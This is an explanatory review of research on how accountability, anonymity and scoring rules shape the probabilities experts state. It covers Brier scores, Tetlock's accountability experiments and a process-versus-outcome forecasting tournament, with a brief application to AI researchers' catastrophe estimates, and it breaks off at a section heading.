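# How accountability, anonymity and public attribution change the probabilities experts state

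## What can come between an expert's belief and the probability the expert states?

Governments, companies and researchers regularly ask experts for the probability of an uncertain event, such as a volcano erupting within a year or a new drug failing its final trial. This is called expert elicitation, and people use it mostly when past cases are too few or too different to estimate the probability by counting. The stated probability, the number the expert reports, often matches the expert's private belief, as readers usually assume. But experts state it to other people, perhaps with a reputation, a job or a prize at stake, and that can change the number.

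Psychologists approach the problem through accountability, the expectation that one may have to justify a judgment to others, or will be rewarded or blamed for it. Tetlock and Mellers, in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, a chapter about intelligence analysts, divide accountability into who must answer to whom, for what, under which rules and with what consequences. Meteorologists approached the problem through forecast evaluation, because they can check their forecasts against the next day's weather. Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, called the match between a forecaster's judgment and the forecast they issue consistency. Murphy distinguished this from quality, the match between forecasts and what then happens, and from value, the benefit to people who act on the forecasts.

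### One belief, several numbers

Marta, an invented volcanologist, privately thinks a certain volcano has a 30 percent chance of erupting in the next twelve months. Most of her colleagues say about 10 percent.

In a private note to a friend in the field, Marta puts the probability of an eruption at about 30 percent, while her colleagues put it at 10. A newspaper then asks her for a signed article. If she prints 30 and nothing happens, she will be blamed for scaring off the tourists, whereas a mistake she shares with her colleagues will do her little harm. So she writes 15. This is herding, which means stating a forecast closer to the consensus than one's own information warrants. If she lowered her estimate because she thought her colleagues knew something she didn't, she would be learning from them, not herding. She could also exaggerate, which means stating a forecast further from the consensus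 than her information warrants. She might write 50 because nobody forgives a missed eruption, or because a bolder number gets more attention. Forecasters can excuse an inflated probability with what Tetlock and Mellers call the "I-made-the-right-mistake" defence, that underestimating a danger is much worse than overestimating it.

Meteorologists call all of these departures hedging. In Murphy's usage, as Wilson and Ebert explain in their guide to hedging in weather forecasts, a forecaster hedges whenever judgment and forecast differ, for example by believing 50 percent and issuing 20. The term can be confusing at first because in ordinary speech a person hedges by saying 60 percent when asked for a plain yes or no. Under Murphy's definition, someone who believes 60 percent hedges by answering "yes" rather than by saying 60 percent.

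Finally, Marta enters a forecasting contest, where the organisers will compare her probability with what the volcano does. The probability she should enter depends on the scoring formula.

### The Brier score

The most familiar formula for scoring probability forecasts comes from *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950). Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, worried that forecasters who know how they will be scored may forecast something other than what they expect in order to score better. He proposed squaring the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

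Suppose Marta enters 30 percent and the volcano erupts. In the one-sided version of the score, which runs from 0 to 1, she gets (1 − 0.30)² = 0.49. If the volcano stays quiet, she gets (0 − 0.30)² = 0.09, and lower is better. Brier's original version adds the same calculation for "no eruption", to which she has implicitly given 70 percent. That doubles the results to 0.98 and 0.18, on a scale from 0 to 2. Both versions are in use, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing its scale. A forecaster who answers 50 percent to everything scores 0.25 on the 0–1 scale but 0.5 on the 0–2 scale, where 0.25 is a much better result. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) reports a ten-month tournament on world events and uses the 0–2 scale, on which a forecaster who gives 75 percent to something that then happens scores 0.125.

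Before the year is out, Marta doesn't know which of the two scores she will get, so she has to weigh them by her own belief. On the 0–1 scale, entering 30 gives her an expected score of 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21. Entering the 15 from her newspaper article gives 0.2325, and entering 50 gives 0.25. In general, someone who believes *p* and states *q* can expect a score of *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)². The forecaster controls only the second term, which is the penalty for shading the number and is zero only when *q* equals *p*. Statisticians call a score strictly proper when forecasters can get their best expected result only by stating what they believe.

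Some other formulas lack this property. If the contest organisers used the plain distance between forecast and outcome, without squaring it, Marta's expected score would be 0.3 × (1 − *q*) + 0.7 × *q*, or 0.3 + 0.4*q*. That is lowest when *q* is zero, so she would do best to enter zero for a danger she rates at three in ten. Even a proper score can fail to encourage honesty if the forecaster cares about something besides the expected score. When only first place wins a prize, for example, an extreme forecast may give a better chance of winning than an honest, moderate one.

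No one can detect shading from a single result either. If Marta enters 15 percent and the volcano stays quiet, she scores 0.0225, which is better than the 0.09 her honest number would have earned.

### Who sees the answer, and what else the expert must supply

Anyone who sets up an elicitation decides, deliberately or by default, who will be able to link the answer to the expert, whether the expert has to give reasons, and whether anyone will score the answer for accuracy. These choices often vary together. For example, a signed newspaper article names the expert and usually includes an argument, but its forecasts are rarely scored, while a forecasting tournament may score every answer without publishing any names. When researchers compare two such settings and find different probabilities, they can't tell which choice caused the difference.

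Having to give reasons can affect an expert in more than one way. If Marta has to defend her 30 percent in writing, she will probably go back to the seismic records, but she may also drift towards a number that is easier to defend. Psychologists call it process accountability when people answer for how they reached a judgment, and outcome accountability when they answer for whether it proved accurate.

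Anonymity needs more care, because the word covers three separate conditions. An expert can be anonymous to the public, to fellow panellists (peers), or to the researchers who run the study, and having one of these doesn't guarantee the others. Some common arrangements look like this:

| Can these people link the answer to the expert? | Public | Peers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed article | Yes | Yes | Yes |
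| Panel that debates openly and publishes only an average | No | Yes | Yes |
| Panel whose members answer under codes that the organisers hold | No | No | Yes |
| Questionnaire with no name and no traceable code | No | No | No |

Experts described as "anonymous" in a report could be in any of the last three rows. In the second row, Marta still has to face her colleagues, whose judgement may matter most to her. Chang and colleagues' tournament is closer to the third. Trained raters judged other forecasters' written reasons after the organisers removed the names and probabilities, but the organisers tracked every participant and sent out regular feedback.

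Confidentiality differs from anonymity from the researchers because the researchers know who gave each answer, and the expert has to trust their promise not to disclose it. Study instructions can present the two as a single promise. Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, told participants that their notes would be "completely confidential and not traceable to you personally". To back up the stronger promise, that the notes would be untraceable, they had participants invent a five-digit code to use in place of a name and told them that researchers at another institution would do the analysis.

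The effect of anonymity on the stated probability depends on how well protected the expert believes she is. If the agency that funds Marta's observatory runs the survey, a promise of confidentiality may not reassure her. If only six people in the world study her volcano, a paragraph of technical reasons could identify her as surely as a signature. Full anonymity also limits the researchers. Without some kind of code, they can't check who is answering, ask follow-up questions, or score the same person's forecasts over time.

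### What the studies measure

Experiments on these choices look at several outcomes, and a change that improves one may do nothing for another, or harm it.

Chang and colleagues measured effort, or how hard people work on the answer, with an index of four counts: how often a participant forecast on each question, how many links their written justifications contained, how many news stories they opened, and how many longer comments they wrote. They chose these counts because people who did more of these things in earlier years of the tournament had forecast more accurately.

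Extremity is how close a stated probability is to 0 or 100 percent, so 5 and 95 percent are equally extreme. Conformity is how close it is to the consensus, or to what the expert thinks the audience believes. If everyone else in the field says 1 percent, the conformist answer is extreme, so a cautious expert cannot be both moderate and conformist.

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Brier gives an early example of 85 rain forecasts. It rained only half the time when the stated chance was 80 percent or higher, and in 7 percent of cases when it was below 20 percent. Rain was more common when the stated chance was higher, but the highest forecasts were much too high. Accuracy is broader than calibration, and researchers usually measure it with the Brier score. A forecaster can be well calibrated and still not very useful. In another of Brier's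 examples, it rained on three occasions out of ten. Someone who said 30 percent every time would have been perfectly calibrated and scored 0.42 on the 0–2 scale. The actual forecasts separated wet occasions from dry ones fairly well and scored better, at 0.19.

To compare shifts in stated probabilities, researchers often convert the probabilities to log-odds, the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the stated probability. On this scale a move from 1 to 2 percent is about as large as a move from 50 to 67 percent, although the first is 1 percentage point and the second is 17.

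### Changing one's mind, or changing one's answer

Suppose an editor asks Marta to defend her figure in print, and it drops from 30 to 20 percent. She may have gone back to the gas readings, found them less alarming than she remembered, and changed her mind. Or she may still believe 30 percent and have chosen 20 because it will cause less trouble. The editor sees the same figure in both cases. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews experiments on people who expect to have to justify themselves. One of its main questions is whether accountability changes how people think or only what they say they think.

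If the editor's demand made Marta think again, it changed her belief, for better or worse, and anyone who wants her considered view should keep making such demands. If she only adjusted her answer, the published number reflects her belief less accurately, and a promise of anonymity might lead her to state 30 again.

Most experiments can't show whether an audience changes people's beliefs or only the probabilities they state. A typical experiment randomly assigns people to answer privately or to expect an audience, then compares the averages. Random assignment lets researchers attribute a difference to the audience, but they can learn about a belief only through another report of it.

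Tetlock and colleagues asked 325 participants for their opinions on four political issues. Some expected to justify those opinions afterwards to another participant whose politics they had heard about. Everyone marked their opinions on rating scales that the discussion partner would see, and wrote down private thoughts on sheets identified only by a code. Among participants who wrote their thoughts first, those expecting a discussion shifted their stated opinions towards the listener's views. The shift shrank but did not vanish when the researchers statistically controlled for the content of the private thoughts. This suggests that the shift came partly from changes in what people thought and partly from how they presented their views.

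That reading is only as good as the thought lists, though. A person who is about to face a conservative may jot down conservative arguments as rehearsal, without believing them any more than before. Tetlock and colleagues granted something similar about another of their results. People who had already taken a stand, and expected to defend it, wrote simpler and more one-sided thoughts, and the researchers accepted that this fitted an inner change as well as it fitted an effort to look good. They thought that both were probably at work. (These were also political opinions, and there is no guarantee that probabilities behave in the same way.)

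Researchers can narrow down why an expert's stated probability shifts by mentioning the audience only after the expert has finished studying the evidence. Extra study then can't explain the shift, although second thoughts still can. Researchers can also collect a private number first and a public one from the same person later, but the expert may stick to the first number to look consistent. Or they can collect the number in private and pay the expert according to a proper scoring rule, which gives the expert a reason to be honest. This works only if the event resolves soon enough for the expert to be paid.

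### Events that nobody can check in time

Shading in forecasts like Marta's about the volcano can at least be corrected later. Once she has made a few dozen of them, somebody can count how often the events she gave a 30 percent chance happened and adjust for her habits. This works whatever her reason for shading, as long as she does it consistently.

There is no record to consult for distant or unrepeated events. Tetlock and Mellers list objections that people raise to scoring even ordinary political forecasts. A warning may lead governments to prevent the event it predicted, which makes the forecaster look wrong. Deadlines are also arbitrary. Someone who predicted in 1988 that the Soviet Union would collapse within ten years but not within five could be called either mistaken or far more perceptive than other forecasters. Tetlock and Mellers still think rough scores with known limits are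 worth having, and that seems right for events a few months or years away.

All of these objections apply to an expert's catastrophe probability (informally "p(doom)"), meaning the probability that artificial intelligence causes human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss. The period may be decades long, and there is only one trial. If extinction happens, nobody will be left to score the forecast, and if the period passes safely, that is what someone who said 10 percent expected anyway. A survey that asks AI researchers for this number therefore can't offer them a credible reward for accuracy, so nothing offsets the influence of the audience and the demand for reasons. Yates found that people who use probability forecasts care whether a forecast was categorically right, pay special attention to how extreme it is, and want a good explanation with it. Without an outcome to check,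 they can judge a forecast only by its extremity and its explanation.

Even if forecasts were eventually scored, the Brier score would do little to discourage experts from misstating small probabilities. An expert who believes 10 percent and says 1 percent worsens their expected score by 0.0081 on the 0–1 scale, the same as one who believes 50 percent and says 59. But the first shift is much larger in log-odds, about as large as going from 50 percent to 92, and a government using the forecast to decide how much to spend on prevention would be working from a tenth of the risk the expert believes there is.

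## Does expecting to justify a judgment make people think harder?

An editor who asks Marta to defend her 30 percent may hope she will go back to the seismic records. Psychologists have studied the effect of such requests in laboratories since the 1970s, mostly with students and seldom with probabilities. They have found that having to give reasons makes people think harder in some circumstances, but that harder thinking doesn't always lead to a better answer.

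### What participants hear, and when they hear it

Researchers use a few sentences of instructions to make participants expect an audience. In the 1989 experiment on political opinions, Tetlock and colleagues told the accountable participants that later in the session they would have to explain and justify their opinions to another participant in a taped conversation. A third of them learned nothing about the listener, and the others learned that the listener was either consistently liberal or consistently conservative. The experimenter also had the accountable participants sign their names, supposedly to help match them with their discussion partners.

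The data are what participants wrote while they expected the conversation. Expecting it clearly affected them. Accountable participants rated their nervousness at 4.30 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.11 in the private group, though they also reported having more fun.

Other researchers vary who will hear the justification. Sedikides, Herbst and colleagues (2002), in *Accountability as a Deterrent to Self-Enhancement*, had 77 students write a one-page essay on whether the United States should explore Mars and then grade it themselves. Before grading, about half learned they would have ten minutes to defend their grades to "Chris Becker", a prize-winning doctoral student in the next office. Researchers also vary when participants learn they must justify their judgments, which can be before they see any evidence, after they see it, or after they give an answer.

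These instructions usually change anonymity as well as accountability. People who expect to justify an answer are identifiable, while the private group is anonymous even to the researchers. Sedikides and colleagues tried to separate the two. Their accountable students gave themselves lower grades than the private group did (6.31 against 6.82 on a nine-point scale, a difference that barely reached the usual threshold for statistical significance). In later experiments, Sedikides and colleagues traced this modesty to being identifiable, which made students expect an evaluation and dwell on their weaknesses. Some of the effects other researchers attribute to having to give reasons may therefore come from being identifiable.

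### Three ways of coping

To measure how hard people think, Tetlock used a coding system that other psychologists had developed in the 1960s. It scores written thoughts from 1 to 7 for integrative complexity, meaning how many sides of a question the writer considers and how well the writer connects them. Someone who writes only that capital punishment is barbaric scores 1. Someone torn between disgust at the crime and the fear of executing an innocent person scores 3, and someone who also works out when one consideration should outweigh the other scores 5. The score does not depend on which side the writer favours or whether the writer is right.

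In a 1983 experiment, *Accountability and complexity of thought*, Tetlock found that people wrote more complex thoughts when they expected to answer to someone whose views they didn't know. The 1989 experiment also varied when participants wrote down their thoughts. Half did so before marking their opinions on the rating scales, and half afterwards, once they had taken a stand. The average complexity scores were as follows.

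| Expected listener | Thoughts written before taking a stand | Thoughts written after taking a stand |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| Views unknown | 2.05 | 1.39 |
| Liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| Conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 |

Only people who had not yet taken a stand and didn't know what the listener thought wrote clearly more complex thoughts than the private group. Tetlock and colleagues call this pre-emptive self-criticism, because people who can't guess which objections are coming have to prepare for several. The gain of about half a point is large relative to the spread between individuals, roughly 0.9 standard deviations when calculated from the reported test statistic. But the average of 2.05 is still well below 3, the score for plainly acknowledging two sides.

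Taking a stand in private didn't simplify people's thoughts (1.64 against 1.56), so the narrower thinking among people who expected to defend their stand depended on the audience as well as the commitment.

People who wrote down their thoughts first shifted their views considerably towards those of a listener whose politics they knew. On a seven-point scale where higher numbers are more liberal, the private group averaged 4.80, those expecting a liberal listener averaged 5.48, and those expecting a conservative averaged 4.36.

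Tetlock and colleagues had predicted this conformity because adopting the listener's position saves people the trouble of working out their own. If that were the reason, people who marked their opinions straight away should have shifted as much as people who wrote about the issues first, but those who answered straight away barely shifted. The researchers concluded that participants had used the writing time to imagine how the listener saw each issue, and had partly adopted that view. The same could happen to experts who have plenty of time to prepare. If Marta knows that the minister she will brief thinks the volcano is harmless, a fortnight's preparation might bring her closer to the minister's view than a quick answer would have.

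### From complex thoughts to accurate answers

Tetlock and Kim (1987), in *Accountability and Judgment Processes in a Personality Prediction Task*, could check whether seeing more sides of a question improves forecasts because their questions had known answers. They showed participants a real person's answers to 16 items on a personality questionnaire and asked them to predict the same person's answers to 16 more. One group believed its predictions were anonymous. Another learned before seeing the first 16 answers that it would have to justify its predictions, and a third learned this only after seeing them.

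The participants who knew beforehand formed more complex impressions, predicted more accurately, and reported confidence that better matched their performance. Those who were told late showed none of these gains, although they had just as much reason to look sensible. The benefit therefore seems to have come from reading the evidence while expecting to justify a judgment about it.

Other experiments by Tetlock in the 1980s fit this explanation. When participants judged a legal case, those who were accountable remembered the evidence better and did not give extra weight to what came first. In another experiment, accountable readers were less likely to assume that an essay expressed its writer's real opinion when the writer had been under pressure to take that side.

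### The conditions in Lerner and Tetlock's review

Lerner and Tetlock reviewed this research in 1999 and concluded that accountability is most likely to prompt effortful, self-critical thought when people learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to answer to an audience whose views they don't know. The most favorable audience also cares about accuracy, is more interested in how people reach a judgment than in which judgment they reach, is reasonably well informed, and has a legitimate reason for asking.

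Each condition rules out an easier response than thinking harder. If Marta learns before she studies the gas readings that she will have to justify her judgment, she can look for holes in her own argument while there is still time to change it. If she learns afterwards, she will mostly look for reasons to support the number she already has. If she doesn't know what her audience thinks, she can't simply agree with it. If her audience wants reassurance or entertainment more than accuracy, she will put her effort into providing that instead. An audience that judges only whether she turned out to be right gives her something to worry about but no guidance on how to do better, although the comparison between process and outcome accountability is less one-sided than this suggests.

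An uninformed audience can't spot a weak step in the reasoning, so a fluent explanation is enough to satisfy it. A person who sees a demand for reasons as illegitimate, because it seems intrusive or manipulative, may put her energy into resisting it or give the shortest answer that will end the conversation.

The evidence for these conditions is uneven. Experiments by Tetlock and his co-authors directly support two, the timing of the demand and ignorance of the audience's views. In *An accountability account*, Hall, Frink and Buckley (2015) pick out the same two when they summarise the 1999 review. Sedikides and colleagues tested the listener's status, which is related to being well informed, and ruled it out as the explanation for the lower grades their students gave themselves. But self-grading is a special case, and a listener's knowledge may matter more when there are technical arguments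 to check.

A good doctoral examination would roughly meet all these conditions, provided the examiners had kept their opinions to themselves. Few experts give probabilities under such conditions. Marta, for example, knows roughly what newspaper readers would like to hear, most of them can't check her reasoning, and she formed her view of the volcano long before the editor rang.

### When more thought makes a judgment worse

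Even under good conditions, people can put their extra effort into the wrong things. Tetlock and Boettger (1989) tested this in *Accountability* using the dilution effect, in which useless information weakens the predictions people draw from useful information.

In one study, 160 undergraduates predicted a student's grade average, with 3.0 as the default if they felt they had nothing to go on. They also judged how likely it was that a psychotherapy patient was a child abuser, on an 11-point scale where 6 meant no more or less likely than anyone else. Some received only strong clues, for example that the student studied either 31 hours a week or 3. Others also read details that at least 80 percent of people in a pretest had rated as worthless for the prediction, such as that he played tennis a few times a month. Two more groups received additional clues, which contradicted the original ones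 for one group and supported them for the other. Before reading anything, half of the undergraduates were told that they would have a taped interview about how they had used the information.

The table gives the average distance between the predictions and the default point, so larger numbers mean more extreme predictions.

| Information | Grades, private | Grades, accountable | Abuse, private | Abuse, accountable |
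|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong clues only | 0.58 | 0.62 | 2.35 | 2.55 |
| Plus useless details | 0.32 | 0.11 | 1.45 | 0.45 |
| Plus contradictory clues | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Plus supporting clues | 0.67 | 0.78 | 2.65 | 3.65 |

Useless details moved everyone's predictions towards the default, but they moved the accountable participants' predictions much further. The written thoughts suggest that people who expected to discuss the information worked hard to find a use for it. One participant decided that the student's cheerfulness was a sign of superficiality, and therefore of poor grades. Another took his occasional tennis as evidence of high energy, and therefore of good grades.

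Tetlock and Boettger designed the experiment to rule out a simpler explanation, that people who must defend a prediction play safe and stay near the middle of the scale. If that were the reason, accountable participants would have given more moderate answers in every condition. They were no more moderate than the private group when given strong clues alone, and they were more extreme when given supporting clues. Participants who thought in more complex ways also made more moderate predictions when given useless details, though complexity explained only part of the effect of accountability.

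In this experiment, accountability made people respond more strongly to the evidence they were given, and whether their predictions became more or less extreme depended on that evidence. For people collecting probabilities, this suggests that requiring reasons won't always make experts state more cautious numbers. The participants did not know the interviewer's views, however, and an audience known to dislike alarming forecasts could well have a different effect.

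The participants may not have made a mistake, either. Tetlock and Boettger point out that people in ordinary conversation expect one another to stick to what is relevant, so a participant could reasonably assume that the researchers had mentioned the tennis for a reason. An expert who receives a thick briefing pack before an elicitation is in much the same position. If Marta's pack has twenty pages about gas and earthquakes and two hundred about the region's geology and history, she may assume that the organisers expect her to use all of it. Having to justify her answer would then make the irrelevant pages more harmful.

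The same mental habit that reduced overconfidence in Tetlock and Kim's experiment produced something like underconfidence in this one. Requiring experts to justify their judgments should therefore improve the calibration of those who were overconfident and worsen that of those who were already underconfident.

### Professionals with a constituency

In *Do the Right Thing*, Brown (1999) recruited account managers, researchers and creative staff from several advertising agencies for a simulated meeting about advertising copy. Participants first judged 12 advertisements privately, then saw research data on them and gave numerical predictions of how much consumers would like each one. Brown varied how informative the research was and how accountable participants expected to be for their predictions, then estimated how much weight each person gave to the research and to their own private judgment.

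When they were accountable, account and research staff, whose superiors respect quantitative analysis, relied more on the research, while creative staff, whose colleagues prize empathy and personal judgment, relied on it less. Each group leaned towards the kind of reasoning that the people it answered to would approve of, and it already knew their views from working with them. Accountability also made the professionals more confident, whether or not their predictions were accurate, whereas Tetlock and Boettger's accountable students had become slightly less confident.

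Yet Brown's accountable participants handled poor evidence better than the students did. When the research was uninformative, they put more weight on their own judgment instead of trying to make use of the research. They knew their trade and could presumably tell when data were of little use for judging an advertisement. The dilution effect may therefore be less of a danger for experts who can recognise irrelevant information in their own field. Pressure to please a constituency is probably a greater danger for experts than for students, who have no professional constituency in the laboratory.

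Knowing a superior's view can also reduce accuracy. In *The social context of accountability*, a thesis at Virginia Tech, 191 people rated others' job performance, some of them expecting a supervisor to review their ratings. Accountable raters who knew the supervisor's view were less accurate. The thesis found no evidence for its other hypothesis, that accountability would make raters think in more complex ways.

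Extra effort doesn't always improve judgment. Simonson and Nye (1992) tested accountability on a range of standard decision errors and found that it reduced some but not others. Lerner and Tetlock's explanation is that effort can't supply a statistical rule a person has never learned. For example, expecting an interview won't teach someone that small samples give erratic results. Ruscio (2000), in *The Role of Complex Thought in Clinical Prediction*, found a similar limit with 112 participants who made the kind of predictions that clinicians make about patients. Accountability improved how they set their confidence in some conditions, but it didn't make their predictions more accurate.

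### How large and how reliable the effects are

Aleksovska and colleagues (2019) reviewed five decades of accountability experiments. They searched five databases for work published up to 2016, screened more than 6,500 records, and included 211 studies containing 266 experiments. With this much evidence, it is very unlikely that accountability has no effect at all. But the experiments measure such different things that they don't yield one meaningful figure for the size of the effect. They include studies of wage bargaining, auditors' judgments about fraud, ratings of job applicants, and feedback among academy soccer players aged 10 to 12. An average across them would be a poor guide to how accountability changes the probabilities people state.

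In the 1989 study of political opinions, accountability had a large effect on complexity, at 0.9 standard deviations. The effect on students' self-grading was about half that. The findings on dilution matter most for forecasts but are less secure. Tetlock and Boettger had 10 people in each condition, or 20 after pooling the favourable and unfavourable versions of each story. Based on their test statistics, if accountability had no influence on dilution, differences as large as theirs would still occur by chance about 2 percent of the time for the grades and 4 percent for the abuse judgments. The results were similar on both tasks, which is encouraging, although the same undergraduates did both. Small experiments that just reach significance tend to overstate effects, so the true influence of accountability on dilution is probably smaller than the table suggests.

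Possible publication bias is another reason for caution. Aleksovska and colleagues drew on published articles and books and some conference papers, so they would have missed a thesis that failed to find the predicted rise in complexity. The early evidence also came from few researchers. Hall and colleagues report that a 1998 search of the management and psychology literature found fewer than 50 references to accountability, about half of them by five researchers and their co-authors. For their own review, they found 234 articles, including 57 experimental or field studies of organisations published since 1998, and they describe the results on important outcomes as mixed. They attribute the inconsistency mainly to differences in circumstances, and suggest that both too little and too much accountability can do harm.

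The general finding that accountability helps or harms judgment depending on timing and audience is therefore more reliable than any particular number. Studies using several kinds of task support it, and the professionals in Brown's study behaved much as the theory predicts for people with a known audience.

### From students to experts who give probabilities

Few of these experiments asked for a probability. Participants rated political opinions, predicted grades, or marked a scale whose midpoint meant "average". Useless details moved people towards that midpoint, and so towards the base rate (how common something is in general), which for a rare event may be far below 50 percent. An expert judging something with no known base rate has no such reference point, and these experiments don't show where dilution would move the expert's probability. Tetlock and Mellers do cite two experiments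 in which accountability improved the calibration of probability estimates, one by Tetlock and Kim and one by Siegel-Jacobs and Yates (1996). In both, participants predicted other people's responses, which the researchers already knew.

The laboratory tasks were also stable and brief. Careful reading reliably led to better answers, chance played a small part, and participants had a single session with no opportunity to learn from their mistakes. Careful thought helps less reliably with world events, because it improves a forecast only if the available evidence carries some information about the outcome. Otherwise it may just produce a more elaborate justification.

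The most important difference between the students and experts may be timing. The students who benefited knew before they saw any evidence that they would have to justify their judgments. Experts have usually studied the evidence for years before anyone asks them for a probability, and many have already told colleagues what they think. They are more like the participants in Tetlock and Kim's experiment who learned too late that they would have to justify their judgments, or those in the 1989 study who had already taken a stand and then wrote simpler thoughts in its defence. Experts also tend to know what their audience believes. This evidence suggests that telling an AI researcher to justify a catastrophe probability she settled on years ago is more likely to improve her defence of the number than its accuracy.

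Organisers can partly recreate the favourable order. They could tell experts at the outset that they will have to explain their answers to a well-informed reviewer whose opinion they don't know, then show them evidence they have not yet seen, and only then ask for a probability. Expecting to explain themselves could affect how the experts weigh the new evidence, but it would come too late to affect how they took in what they already knew.

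## Should forecasters answer for their reasoning or for their results?

Most of the experiments above asked people to explain their judgments, which is called process accountability. Marta's observatory could instead use outcome accountability, keeping a tally of what the volcano did after each of her forecasts. For a long time, laboratory studies mostly favoured process accountability. A large forecasting tournament later favoured outcome accountability by a modest margin, but under conditions that can't be reproduced when forecasting rare catastrophes.

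### The laboratory case for judging the process

*Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) reviews the laboratory work. People who had to answer for how they reached a decision searched for information more thoroughly, and were less inclined to keep putting money into a failing project, than people who had to answer for the result. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates found that process accountability also improved calibration, which is the result closest to expert forecasting.

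Psychologists offer two explanations. The first is that Marta may tense up and think rigidly if her job depends on whether the volcano erupts, because she can't control that. If she is judged on her method instead, she is safe as long as she can defend it. The second is that outcome accountability gives forecasters no guidance. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates compared it to shouting "get a hit" at a baseball batter.

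Patil and colleagues doubt that these experiments resemble real workplaces. Participants who had to explain their process usually didn't know what the evaluator regarded as a good one, and Tetlock's students thought hardest under the same kind of uncertainty. In most organisations people know the approved procedure and can follow it even when it is a bad one. Participants judged on process could also usually expect an interview about their thinking, while many of those judged on outcomes got only a bonus for hitting a target. Some of the benefit of process accountability may therefore have come from feeling that somebody valued their thinking.

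The effect of process accountability also depends on the task. De Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011), in *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance*, ran three studies in which people judged something from several clues. Process accountability improved judgments in the simpler tasks, where each clue added its own fixed amount to the answer, as if rising gas always raised the danger of an eruption by one amount and tremors by another. It had no such advantage when the clues interacted, as they would if rising gas mattered only when something was blocking the vent. De Langhe and colleagues explain that having to justify the process helps people work out what each clue is worth, which isn't enough when the worth of one clue depends on another. A later article states its result in its title, *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment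 accuracy nor strategy use*.

### Pooling the experiments

Sharon, Drach-Zahavy and Srulovici (2022), in *The Effect of Outcome vs. Process Accountability-Focus on Performance*, pooled nine experiments that directly compared outcome accountability with process accountability. Overall they found almost no difference, with outcome accountability ahead by 0.09 standard deviations and a confidence interval that included zero. But the results varied between experiments far more than chance would explain, so they split the experiments by task complexity. Outcome accountability did better by 0.48 standard deviations in the six experiments with complex tasks, while process accountability did better by 0.96 in the three with simple tasks.

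This matches what de Langhe and colleagues found, but the split between simple and complex tasks is fragile. Two doctoral students in nursing rated the complexity of each task, and some of the resulting classifications are odd. Two experiments on predicting the performance of job applicants were put in different groups because their ratings differed by one point, and inventing ideas for new products got the lowest possible complexity rating. Results still varied widely within each group. The table of experiments also seems to contain an error, since it gives the same two group sizes, 207 and 215, for a business simulation and for the forecasting tournament described below. Sharon and colleagues also had to leave out the laboratory study most relevant to probabilities, by Siegel-Jacobs and Yates, because the article didn't report enough data.

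Outcome accountability does not always work better for complex tasks. Van Rinsum (2020), in *How to improve project funding decisions*, reports an eye-tracking experiment in which people held accountable for their process made better funding decisions than people held accountable for their outcomes, despite the concern that focusing on process would distract them with unimportant detail.

### Ten months of forecasting world events

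Chang and colleagues tested the question on the kind of judgment experts are asked to make in practice. Their tournament, which ran from August 2014 to June 2015, was the fourth season of a competition sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. The 1,850 participants were mostly American men, and nearly all had a university degree. They could answer up to 137 questions, such as whether Russia would annex more Ukrainian territory before the new year or whether North Korea would test a long-range missile before June, and could revise each forecast until the question closed.

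Participants first took a 90-minute online course in forecasting technique, which taught them, for example, to look up how often similar events had happened before and to review their own mistakes. Chang and colleagues then randomly assigned them to one of three kinds of accountability. Outcome-accountable forecasters were told that only their accuracy counted and that they could pursue it however they liked. Process-accountable forecasters were told that only the quality of their method counted, so bad luck on a question couldn't hurt their score. Under hybrid accountability, accuracy and method counted equally. Some participants in each group worked alone, and others in teams.

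The process score ran from 0 to 100. Half of it came from the four measures of effort described earlier, weighted equally. The other half came from trained forecasters in a separate part of the tournament, who rated written justifications from 1 to 5 for how useful they were and how well they applied the course. Each justification got about 11 ratings on average, and the researchers corrected for unusually harsh or lenient raters. Participants knew in general how the researchers computed the effort half, but not which behaviours it counted, so they couldn't easily inflate it.

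Chang and colleagues averaged the forecasts within each group and scored the averages with the Brier score on the 0–2 scale, where lower is better.

| Group | Brier score of the averaged forecasts |
|---|---|
| Outcome accountability | 0.277 |
| Hybrid accountability | 0.297 |
| Process accountability | 0.330 |
| Outcome accountability, without the course | 0.269 |
| Separate platform: outcome accountability | 0.282 |
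| Separate platform: no accountability | 0.411 |

A forecaster who gave the correct answer the same probability on every yes-or-no question would score 0.277 with a probability of about 63 percent, 0.330 with about 59 percent, and 0.411 with about 55 percent. The advantage of outcome over process accountability is statistically solid but not large, and being held accountable at all appears to matter more than whether forecasters answer for their results or their reasoning.

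The difference between individuals was even smaller. The typical process-accountable forecaster scored about 0.018 worse than the typical outcome-accountable one, roughly a third of the gap between the group averages, and Chang and colleagues found no reliable difference on a second measure of accuracy. Hybrid and outcome-accountable individuals were about equally accurate. Averaging the forecasts widened the gap, possibly because people who follow the same guidelines make similar mistakes, which don't cancel out. The study didn't test this explanation.

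### A gap that grew

Outcome-accountable forecasters' lead grew as each question approached its deadline, and it was larger on questions that opened late in the season than on early ones. On the Brier score, the growth within questions is clearer than the growth over the season, which is marginal for the group averages. The growth over the season looks much stronger on the second measure, the plain distance between forecast and outcome. But plain distance rewards extreme forecasts, as Marta's contest showed, so a group could score better on it over the season just by becoming bolder.

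Among individuals, the outcome and process groups were about equally accurate on early questions and diverged later. This pattern fits Chang and colleagues' explanation that people judged on results experiment and adjust to what works, while people judged on method stay close to the approved one. It fits less well with the idea that the mere prospect of a score makes people careful, because the outcome group should then have led from the start. Everyone could see how the questions turned out, but process-accountable forecasters got the details of their Brier scores only after the season ended.

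In all three groups, forecasters who reported using the course's techniques more often were more accurate. Yet the process group, which had the strongest incentive to use them, was the least accurate. Perhaps people who used the techniques by choice applied them to the questions where they helped, while the incentive led people to use them more mechanically.

### Better explanations from worse forecasters

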